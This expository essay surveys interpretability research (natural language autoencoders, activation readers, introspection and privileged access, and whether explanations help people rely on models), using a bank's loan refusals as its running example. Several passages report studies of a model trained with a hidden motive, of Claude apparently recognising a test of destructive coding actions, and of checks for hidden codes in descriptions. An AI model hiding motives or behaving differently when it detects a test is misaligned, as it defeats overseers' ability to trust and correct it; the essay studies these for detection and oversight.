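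loss = average of ‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²

To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation *m*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

Suppose there are two activations, (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and guessing that average for both gives a squared error of 9 + 1 = 10 each time. If the reconstructor produces (2, 2) and (−1, −1), the squared errors are 2 and 4, which average 3. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

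Training started with examples to imitate, because untrained copies produce nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. The two were then trained together. The verbalizer became more likely to write descriptions that led to a smaller reconstruction error, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations more accurately from them. After this joint training, the systems for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

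The loss does not require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The final method therefore penalises wording that strays too far from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor appears to rely on what the words mean.

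### "Because of them"

A description can have a clear meaning and lead to a good reconstruction but still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description has to identify the activation for the reconstructor, but doesn't have to explain what the activation does. For example, given the description "large existing debts; the model is about to refuse because of them", the reconstructor may need only the words about debts and refusal. If a recent move caused the refusal instead, "because of them" is false, but the score falls only if that phrase makes the reconstruction less accurate. The training therefore hardly tests the causal claim, which is what makes the description an explanation.

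Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much truth matters to the score by deleting one claim at a time from descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score favours truth to some extent. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, and both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the text, and that true claims do well because they are usually close. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although a score that strongly favoured truth should have reduced it. The experiment covered only claims about the text the model had read, so it provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

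### Rabbit, mouse and Russian

Other methods are therefore needed to check whether the descriptions are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference in its outputs to the model's activation at the line break. The planned rhyme changed as intended about half the time, in one case to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings made little sense.

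The edit contained "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and made the same kind of adjustment, odd answers became more common, although the edit didn't refer to odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but not that this proves the model held a belief about the reward. The effect was also fragile, and the experiment apparently did not work through Anthropic's public interface.

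The descriptions have also helped researchers find a fault in a model's training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected that the training data paired some prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched it.

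That discovery is good evidence that the descriptions were informative, but they may not have been needed to make it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a summary of the behaviour alone. Opus 4.1 named the faulty data as its first guess in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 included it among its first three guesses in six of ten.

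In another test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, and an automated auditor had to discover it without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the descriptions and in under 3 per cent without them. This is a large improvement for a researcher who can investigate many times, but a borrower who gets only one explanation needs a much higher success rate.

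The most important claims in these descriptions are often the hardest to check. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested that it recognised the test 16 per cent of the time, although it never wrote this. The figure was below 1 per cent for real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more realistic prompts tended to lower such figures, as expected if the descriptions track whether Claude recognises a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that the figures would also fall if the activations merely registered that a prompt looked artificial.

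### What the descriptions leave out

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether activation readers help explain ordinary behaviour, where nobody has planted a secret. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked about a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 answers it said the function returns 2 to 9. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model, which made the mistake in only one of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

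The researchers collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. Results were similar with two other predicting models and with more questions to the readers.

The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely said that one caused the other. They did so for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the change altered the behaviour. A loan officer would similarly learn that the bank's model had registered the debts, the move and the coming refusal, which are already in the file or the decision, but would rarely learn whether the debts or the move caused the refusal.

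This also suggests why activation readers do better at finding secret words. A planted word stands out because nothing else in the conversation accounts for it, while the cause of an ordinary refusal is one of many facts in the application. The test did not let the predictor alter the model or the prompt, and better readers might still extract the missing connection. But the result is discouraging, and it is the most relevant evidence so far on whether activation readers can explain everyday decisions.

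Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether descriptions of its activations revealed if the square had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of their design changes raised it. This may be because activations carry little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

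### The white jacket

Descriptions also contain false details. One description of the carrot poem quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another cited a particular chronicle that the passage didn't include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest some rules of thumb for reading around such errors:

- Trust broad themes more than names, quotations and other specifics.
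- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.
- Check claims about the text against the text itself.
- Confirm a claim about the model's reasoning by another method before relying on it.

The first two rules are based on measurements of claims about the text, and they may not hold for claims about reasoning. If the descriptions repeatedly mention debt, that may be only because the application lists many debts.

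Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce errors in the descriptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones during training. In one example, the source text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. Without the extra reward, the description placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. With the reward throughout training, it mentioned only a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Using the reward only for a short final phase made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness. The grader can't check claims about the model's inner state, so it is instructed to neither reward nor penalise them.

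### Sixteen concepts at a time

Restricting the information a reader receives can also make its answers easier to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this with an encoder that compares each token's activation in the model under study, Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 that match most strongly. The reader, a decoder, then answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder does not receive the question, so the concepts it passes on must be useful for many questions.

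The two parts train together by using the model's activations from the middle of a passage of web text to predict how the passage continues. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what the model has assumed about a user, such as their job. A separate program labels each concept from the texts that activate it most, so an auditor who doubts an answer can look up the concepts behind it.

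When Llama wrongly answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90 per cent of cases. The association with dates seems to be a cause of the error, because earlier researchers had corrected such mistakes by suppressing date-related units in the model.

A second example is weaker. Llama usually explained its refusals of dangerous requests by citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. A concept connected with legal language was among the strongest for 48 of the 50 requests. But that concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events, and the researchers did not test whether suppressing the concept would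 change the refusals.

The narrow channel can also block useful information. In one experiment, Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint more often, but it did best with the full activations and no channel. The decoder may also have recovered the hint from the activations of the user's message, which would again be text inversion.

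In a concept bottleneck like Koh and colleagues', the prediction has to pass through the concepts, whereas here only the decoder's answer does. The concepts show what the decoder based its answer on, but the bank's model could have refused the loan for a reason that the concepts didn't include.

### From the researcher to the borrower

The computation required is one obstacle to showing such explanations to ordinary users. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing each token of a 2,000-token loan application would take a million tokens, or 300 billion a year for the bank's 300,000 refusals. Describing only ten tokens per application would reduce the yearly total to 1.5 billion, but somebody would have to choose the right ten.

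Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens so that one description covered a longer stretch of text. This helped detect invented facts, which left traces across several tokens, but made it harder to find a secret word, which showed up mainly at one point. The bank would need to know in advance whether the trace it was looking for was spread out or concentrated.

The reader also has to suit the bank's model. Training an autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 16 graphics processors a day and a half, in addition to the warm start. An oracle for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 took only 90 processor-hours. The bank might not have to repeat the training after every small update. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions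 of the original models and saw a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model.

The bank can easily access the model's activations if it runs an open model on its own computers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for several such models and a public website where anyone can try them. If the bank rents a closed model that returns only text, the provider would have to run the reader, and a regulator would need the same access to repeat the reading. Readers start as copies of the model they describe, but whether this gives them privileged access is a separate question.

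Errors are the most serious obstacle. A researcher can treat a description as a hypothesis and test it, but a borrower will probably take it as the reason. Šekrst and Geld worry that phrases such as "Claude's thoughts", from Anthropic's announcement, encourage people to treat the descriptions as testimony, and that a regulator might treat a description that mentions no problem as proof that there is none. Each of Anthropic's autoencoders reads a single layer, and in the test with the hidden motive, the descriptions from later layers left out the motive. A description that leaves out the recent move therefore doesn't show that the move played no part.

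Before putting such descriptions in its letters, the bank would have to measure how often changing the fact they name would reverse the refusal. It could also check each description and send only those that pass. But for a loan application, testing the facts directly with counterfactuals would probably take less work than writing and checking descriptions. Activation readers are more useful when nobody can list the possible causes beforehand, as with the unexpected replies in Russian.

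## Whether a model explains itself better than another system can

Activation readers usually start as copies of the model whose activations they describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of language models, reports that a copy generally describes those activations better than a different model would. One possible reason is *privileged access*, the supposed advantage a model has over other models in describing itself.

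The bank could train its own lending model to explain refusals, or give the same training to a model from another company. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose the privileged access hypothesis, which predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If that is true, the bank should have the lending model explain itself. If the other company's model does equally well, the bank should probably prefer that model, which is less likely to repeat the lending model's mistakes.

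The hypothesis only compares explainers, so it can be true even if self-explanations are poor. A model that is right about itself half the time supports the hypothesis, as long as other models are right about that model less often.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare a model's explanations of itself with another system's, researchers have to train both on the same examples of the model's behaviour and ask both the same questions about it. Otherwise one might do better only because it had more training data. Researchers also have to establish the correct answers by intervening on the model. Having two models each explain both themselves and each other also helps, since a stronger model might explain everything better, including itself.

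Even then, the explainer's answers may come from the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a study in which Llama 3.1 8B was given sentences with labels computed from its own activations and then predicted the labels of new sentences. These predictions were taken as evidence of introspection. But a simple classifier did at least as well using only the numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama did little better than it would have by always guessing the most common label.

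Another example involves temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, and they consider this a minimal case of introspection. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a later finding that models estimate their own temperature no better than they estimate other models' temperatures. They may be estimating it from how random the text looks, which an outsider can do too.

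### The second letter of "Fuji"

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the comparison that later studies build on. They asked a model questions about what it would write, such as the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they checked its answer against what it wrote when given the original prompt in a separate conversation.

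They trained Llama 3.1 70B on up to 30,000 such questions about itself and trained GPT-4o on the same questions about Llama. On kinds of prompt that neither had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

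Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although its training had included no predictions about the new behaviour.

They suggest that the model computes what it would write and then extracts the second character, within its layers. That would explain why the models failed on questions about longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since they can't compose a story in a single step. It would also make the result less useful for explanation, because a model that can simulate its own answer has information about what it would do, which the bank can get by running the model, but not necessarily about why.

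One of their tests came closer to measuring whether a model can explain its answers. The models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself here.

### Similar models as a control

A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, and similarity alone could produce an advantage like the one Binder and colleagues found. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including nearly identical models, some of which differed only in their random starting values.

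They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A language model gives every sentence a probability, so its preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ can be measured directly:

preference = log *p*(*S*₁) − log *p*(*S*₂)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model. They did not, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result, including for random strings of words where no continuation was correct.

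This is good evidence that privileged access does not appear by default, at least for knowledge of language. It is weaker evidence about what training could achieve because Song and colleagues, unlike Binder and colleagues, didn't train their models to report on themselves. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might give a different result.

### Macbeth buys a flat

The bank needs to know how much each fact counted. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to this in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 and had Macbeth choose the flat with the higher weighted sum. The training data included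 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights revealed by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations with those same weights were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for some characters raised the correlations for the others to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised them for new characters, whose preferences the models had to assume for themselves, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

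That is encouraging for a bank that wants its model to report how much debt counts. But Plunkett and colleagues did not have a second model learn from the same choices and report the weights, so the result does not show privileged access. They also point out that learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences without introspection. An outside method was also available, since the researchers had already estimated the weights by fitting a simple statistical model to the choices.

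### Features, patches and hints

Li and colleagues tested whether models can explain their internal computations as well as their outputs. They trained explainers on three kinds of question:

- *What does this feature respond to?* The explainer receives a direction in the activations, found by a sparse autoencoder, and has to describe the inputs that activate it, such as city names. The correct answers come from an automatic labelling procedure.
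- *What happens if this activation changes?* The target model reads "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output changes, and to what.
- *What happens without this part of the input?* The target answers a multiple-choice question that contains a hint, and the explainer has to predict its answer with the hint removed.

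For the second and third kinds, the researchers obtained the correct answers by making the change and running the target. In each case, training minimises

loss = average of −log *p*(correct explanation | question)

which is small when the explainer gives the correct explanation a high probability. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one of 0.9 costs 0.11. For features, the software inserts the direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word. Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B also needed a translation layer to convert the target's numbers into a form they could use.

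The table gives scores for explaining Llama-3.1-8B. For features, another language model compared each description with the label. For full activations, the score is 100 times the correlation between the real pattern of activity and the pattern a simulator predicted from the description.

| Explainer | Features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
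| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The explainers were trained only on features, so full activations tested whether they could handle a new kind of input. Qwen and the 70B model did worse on that test than a method that copied the label of the most similar training feature. Part of their difficulty was in translating activations between models. Training the 70B model's translation layer in advance to match the two models' activations raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8.

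Self-explanation also needed far less training data, which matters because every labelled example costs money. Trained on 0.8 per cent of the features, or about 1,000 per layer, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores, depending on the measure. On three of the four measures, it still beat the copying method using all the data, and on the fourth it scored about four points lower.

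On the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in both directions. These are the percentages of answers that were completely right:

| Model explained | Question | Explained by itself | Explained by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Changed activation | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Changed activation | 48.6 | 41.7 |
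| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed hint | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Before training, Qwen got only 5.0 per cent of the activation questions and 8.9 per cent of the hint questions completely right, so any privileged access it had was of little use without training.

The advantage may again come from simulation. Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by answering the multiple-choice question itself, while Llama has to predict what Qwen would choose. Qwen also got 59.9 per cent of the activation questions right when the researchers trained it without the replacement activation, which is more than Llama got right with it. Most of Qwen's advantage on that task therefore can't come from reading the activation.

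### The sibling's score

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. So did the version trained to follow instructions, at least on features. In a repeat with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-trained version scored 57.1, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5.

Taken literally, the hypothesis fails for descriptions of features, because another model can explain the target equally well or better. The results fit better with the idea that an explainer's similarity to the target matters. Li and colleagues measured how closely each explainer's activations matched the target's on the same text and found that closer models generally gave better descriptions. They conclude that a model is best explained by "itself and its variants". Being good at following instructions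 also seems to help, which may be why Gemma's sibling did best.

They did not try a sibling model on the activation and hint questions, so the advantage there might also come from similarity. Song and colleagues raised the same objection to Binder's experiment.

### An explainer that is no longer the model

Li and colleagues started with two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B and trained one to explain the other, which they left unchanged. The score of 76.2 therefore belongs to a network that differs from the one it explains. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. The trained copy is an attached explainer that started from the same weights as its target.

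Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used a single model for both jobs. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a hint or some other cue, using examples that described its behaviour before the training. To keep that behaviour from drifting, they minimised

loss = error in the explanations + *λ* × change in the model's other answers

The behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the examples no longer matched it. In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour, rather than the old behaviour in the examples, 79 per cent of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals of requests. When the researchers set *λ* to zero, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

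They also replaced activations in the model. Replacements that shifted its answer usually shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty on drift. The model therefore seems to use some of the same computation to answer and to explain, which is the strongest sign of privileged access in any of these experiments. The outdated labels in Cheah and colleagues' training also look less harmful as a result, provided that something limits the drift. But training data from a different model with similar behaviour sometimes worked too.

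### Newer tests

The hint questions have short answers that a model can work out while making its prediction. Karvonen and colleagues ran the comparison on their collection of unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations, where the answers are often long. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given prompt change would alter a behaviour, either their own or the other model's. The model trained on the other did as well as the one trained on itself, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

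In related experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on such predictions about themselves. Both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. A refusal that depends on a long application and several paragraphs of reasoning resembles these cases more than it resembles a one-letter answer with a hint, so this result probably matters most to the bank.

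Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations in all five families of models, of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other explanations came from stronger models in a different family. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with self-explanations and 31.7 per cent with the others. However, the other models had no training on the model in question. They made the same decision and explained their own reasons for it, and those explanations delivered between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain from self-explanations. The comparison also left out sibling models, so it can't separate privileged access from similarity.

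*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark for introspection and concludes that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave, even without special training. It also finds that success does not readily carry over between models or tasks. This fits the other results, in which a model's advantage in explaining itself depends heavily on the question.

### A close relative or an outsider

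Suppose an applicant's file gives a monthly income of "3.000" euros, with a point marking the thousands, and the lending model reads this as three euros and refuses the loan. A copy of the model would probably misread the figure in the same way and attribute the refusal to a very low income, which is a faithful explanation. An unrelated model that reads the figure correctly might attribute the refusal to the applicant's debts, which would be plausible but wrong. If asked whether the refusal was justified, though, the copy would probably answer that it was, while the unrelated model is more likely to recognize that 3,000 euros is not a low income.

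An explainer similar to the lending model should therefore be better at describing what that model did, while an independent one should be better at noticing when it was wrong. Li and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the explanations, so their experiments don't show how often a copy shares the blind spots of the model it explains. The bank could use a copy to explain refusals and an unrelated model to check them.

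Counterfactual tests also add some independence, because their results don't depend on which system wrote the explanation. Li and colleagues themselves write that such explanations must always be validated by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A regulator could train its own copy of an open lending model, but if the model is closed, the developer may be the only one with a copy or a closely related model.

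If the results of Karvonen and colleagues hold for loans, the bank would lose little by using an outside explainer for its refusal letters. The case for using a copy of the model is stronger when engineers want descriptions of features or activations, because unrelated models do much worse at describing these and labelled examples are expensive. However, an older model from the same family might do just as well as a copy.

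## Whether explanations help people judge when to rely on a prediction

A loan officer still has to decide whether to uphold each of the bank's refusals, whichever system explains them. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance.

Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. An officer who always agrees with it also gets 80 right. Because there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. If explanations help the officer catch 10 of the 20 errors without rejecting any right answers, the score rises to 90. If they also lead the officer to reject 10 right answers, the score is still 80. If they only make the officer more confident, the score is 80 as well, though the officer might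 well give them top marks in a questionnaire.

Researchers call it complementary performance when a bank officer and a model together make more accurate decisions than either would alone. If they do worse than the model alone, the bank would get more accurate decisions without the officer, though it may have other reasons to want a person involved.

### Beer reviews with a confidence score

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in those experiments were far more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with help, while the model alone reached 87.0 per cent. An explanation could therefore have improved the results just by persuading people to agree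 with the model more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online. Those who passed a screening test either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw the model's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted, and for the LSAT questions, a short argument by an expert.

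On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was better than either they or the model did alone. They scored 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words. Adding an explanation of any type to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. For the book reviews, by contrast, explanations helped somewhat when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes anyway.

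### Heat maps over the bones

Professionals might make better use of explanations than people recruited online. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged two cases without help and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw explanations.

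*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, describes explanations in the form of heat maps over chest X-rays. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, but this difference may be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

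A heat map over the bones is a clue that something is wrong with a diagnosis of pneumonia, but the clinician has to know what the colours mean and work out why a network would use that part of the image. The experiment tested only one style of explanation, and a sentence such as "this prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better.

Heat maps also added little in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of studies with clinicians. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and scored 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heat maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

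### The rice that the AI missed

People may also ignore the content of an explanation and treat its presence as a sign that the model is competent. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think harder. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75 per cent of the time. Its errors came from overlooking the main source of carbohydrates, such as suggesting a replacement for the carrots on a plate that also had rice.

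Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others went through "cognitive forcing", in which they had to either choose an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared. On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient to remove 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the explanation at once and 27 per cent for those in the cognitive forcing group. Forcing also reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent.

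But across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57 against 56 per cent), which suggests that people also rejected more good suggestions. Forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the design more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a bank that chose software by its loan officers' preferences could end up with the version that helps them catch the fewest errors. Every participant with AI help could see explanations, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions without explanations would have misled people less.

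### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for these results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. In its main example, a model replies that a maze has a way out. A person has to solve the maze to check this, but if the model also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The path serves the same purpose as the two whole numbers that proved a greatest common divisor.

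Highlighted words seldom let a reader check a prediction without reading the whole text. Suppose a film review praises the special effects at length and ends by calling the film terrible, and a model judges the review positive. Highlighting the praise shows why the model made that judgment, but the reader still has to read to the end to find out that it was wrong.

Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. It did in five, and in each of these, people and the model together did better than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed, because people did as well with only the model's answer and confidence.

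*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right 80 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it highlighted went through a wall.

Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50, because following the line there took much less effort than solving the maze. A path written out as "left, up, right" did not help, since people had to trace it square by square. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of one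 cent for each correct maze. People apparently weigh the effort of checking against what a mistake would cost them.

### When a language model explains the answer

Language models usually give reasons along with their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw right and wrong answers from a language model, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

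| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The experiment used questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more likely than the right ones. Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. People agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when the answers came with sources, and adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the overreliance. The sources were genuine and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every reference a language model gives. People opened them only about a quarter of the time.

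These rates also show how an explanation can raise accuracy through persuasion alone. If a model is right 80 times in 100, people who agree with it every time would get 80 answers right. At these rates, people would get about 58 right with no support, 66 with an explanation and 65 with sources. The explanation would seem to help slightly more than the sources, though it makes people worse at catching errors.

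Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one case, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. However, only three explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not plant them, so those questions may have differed in other ways too.

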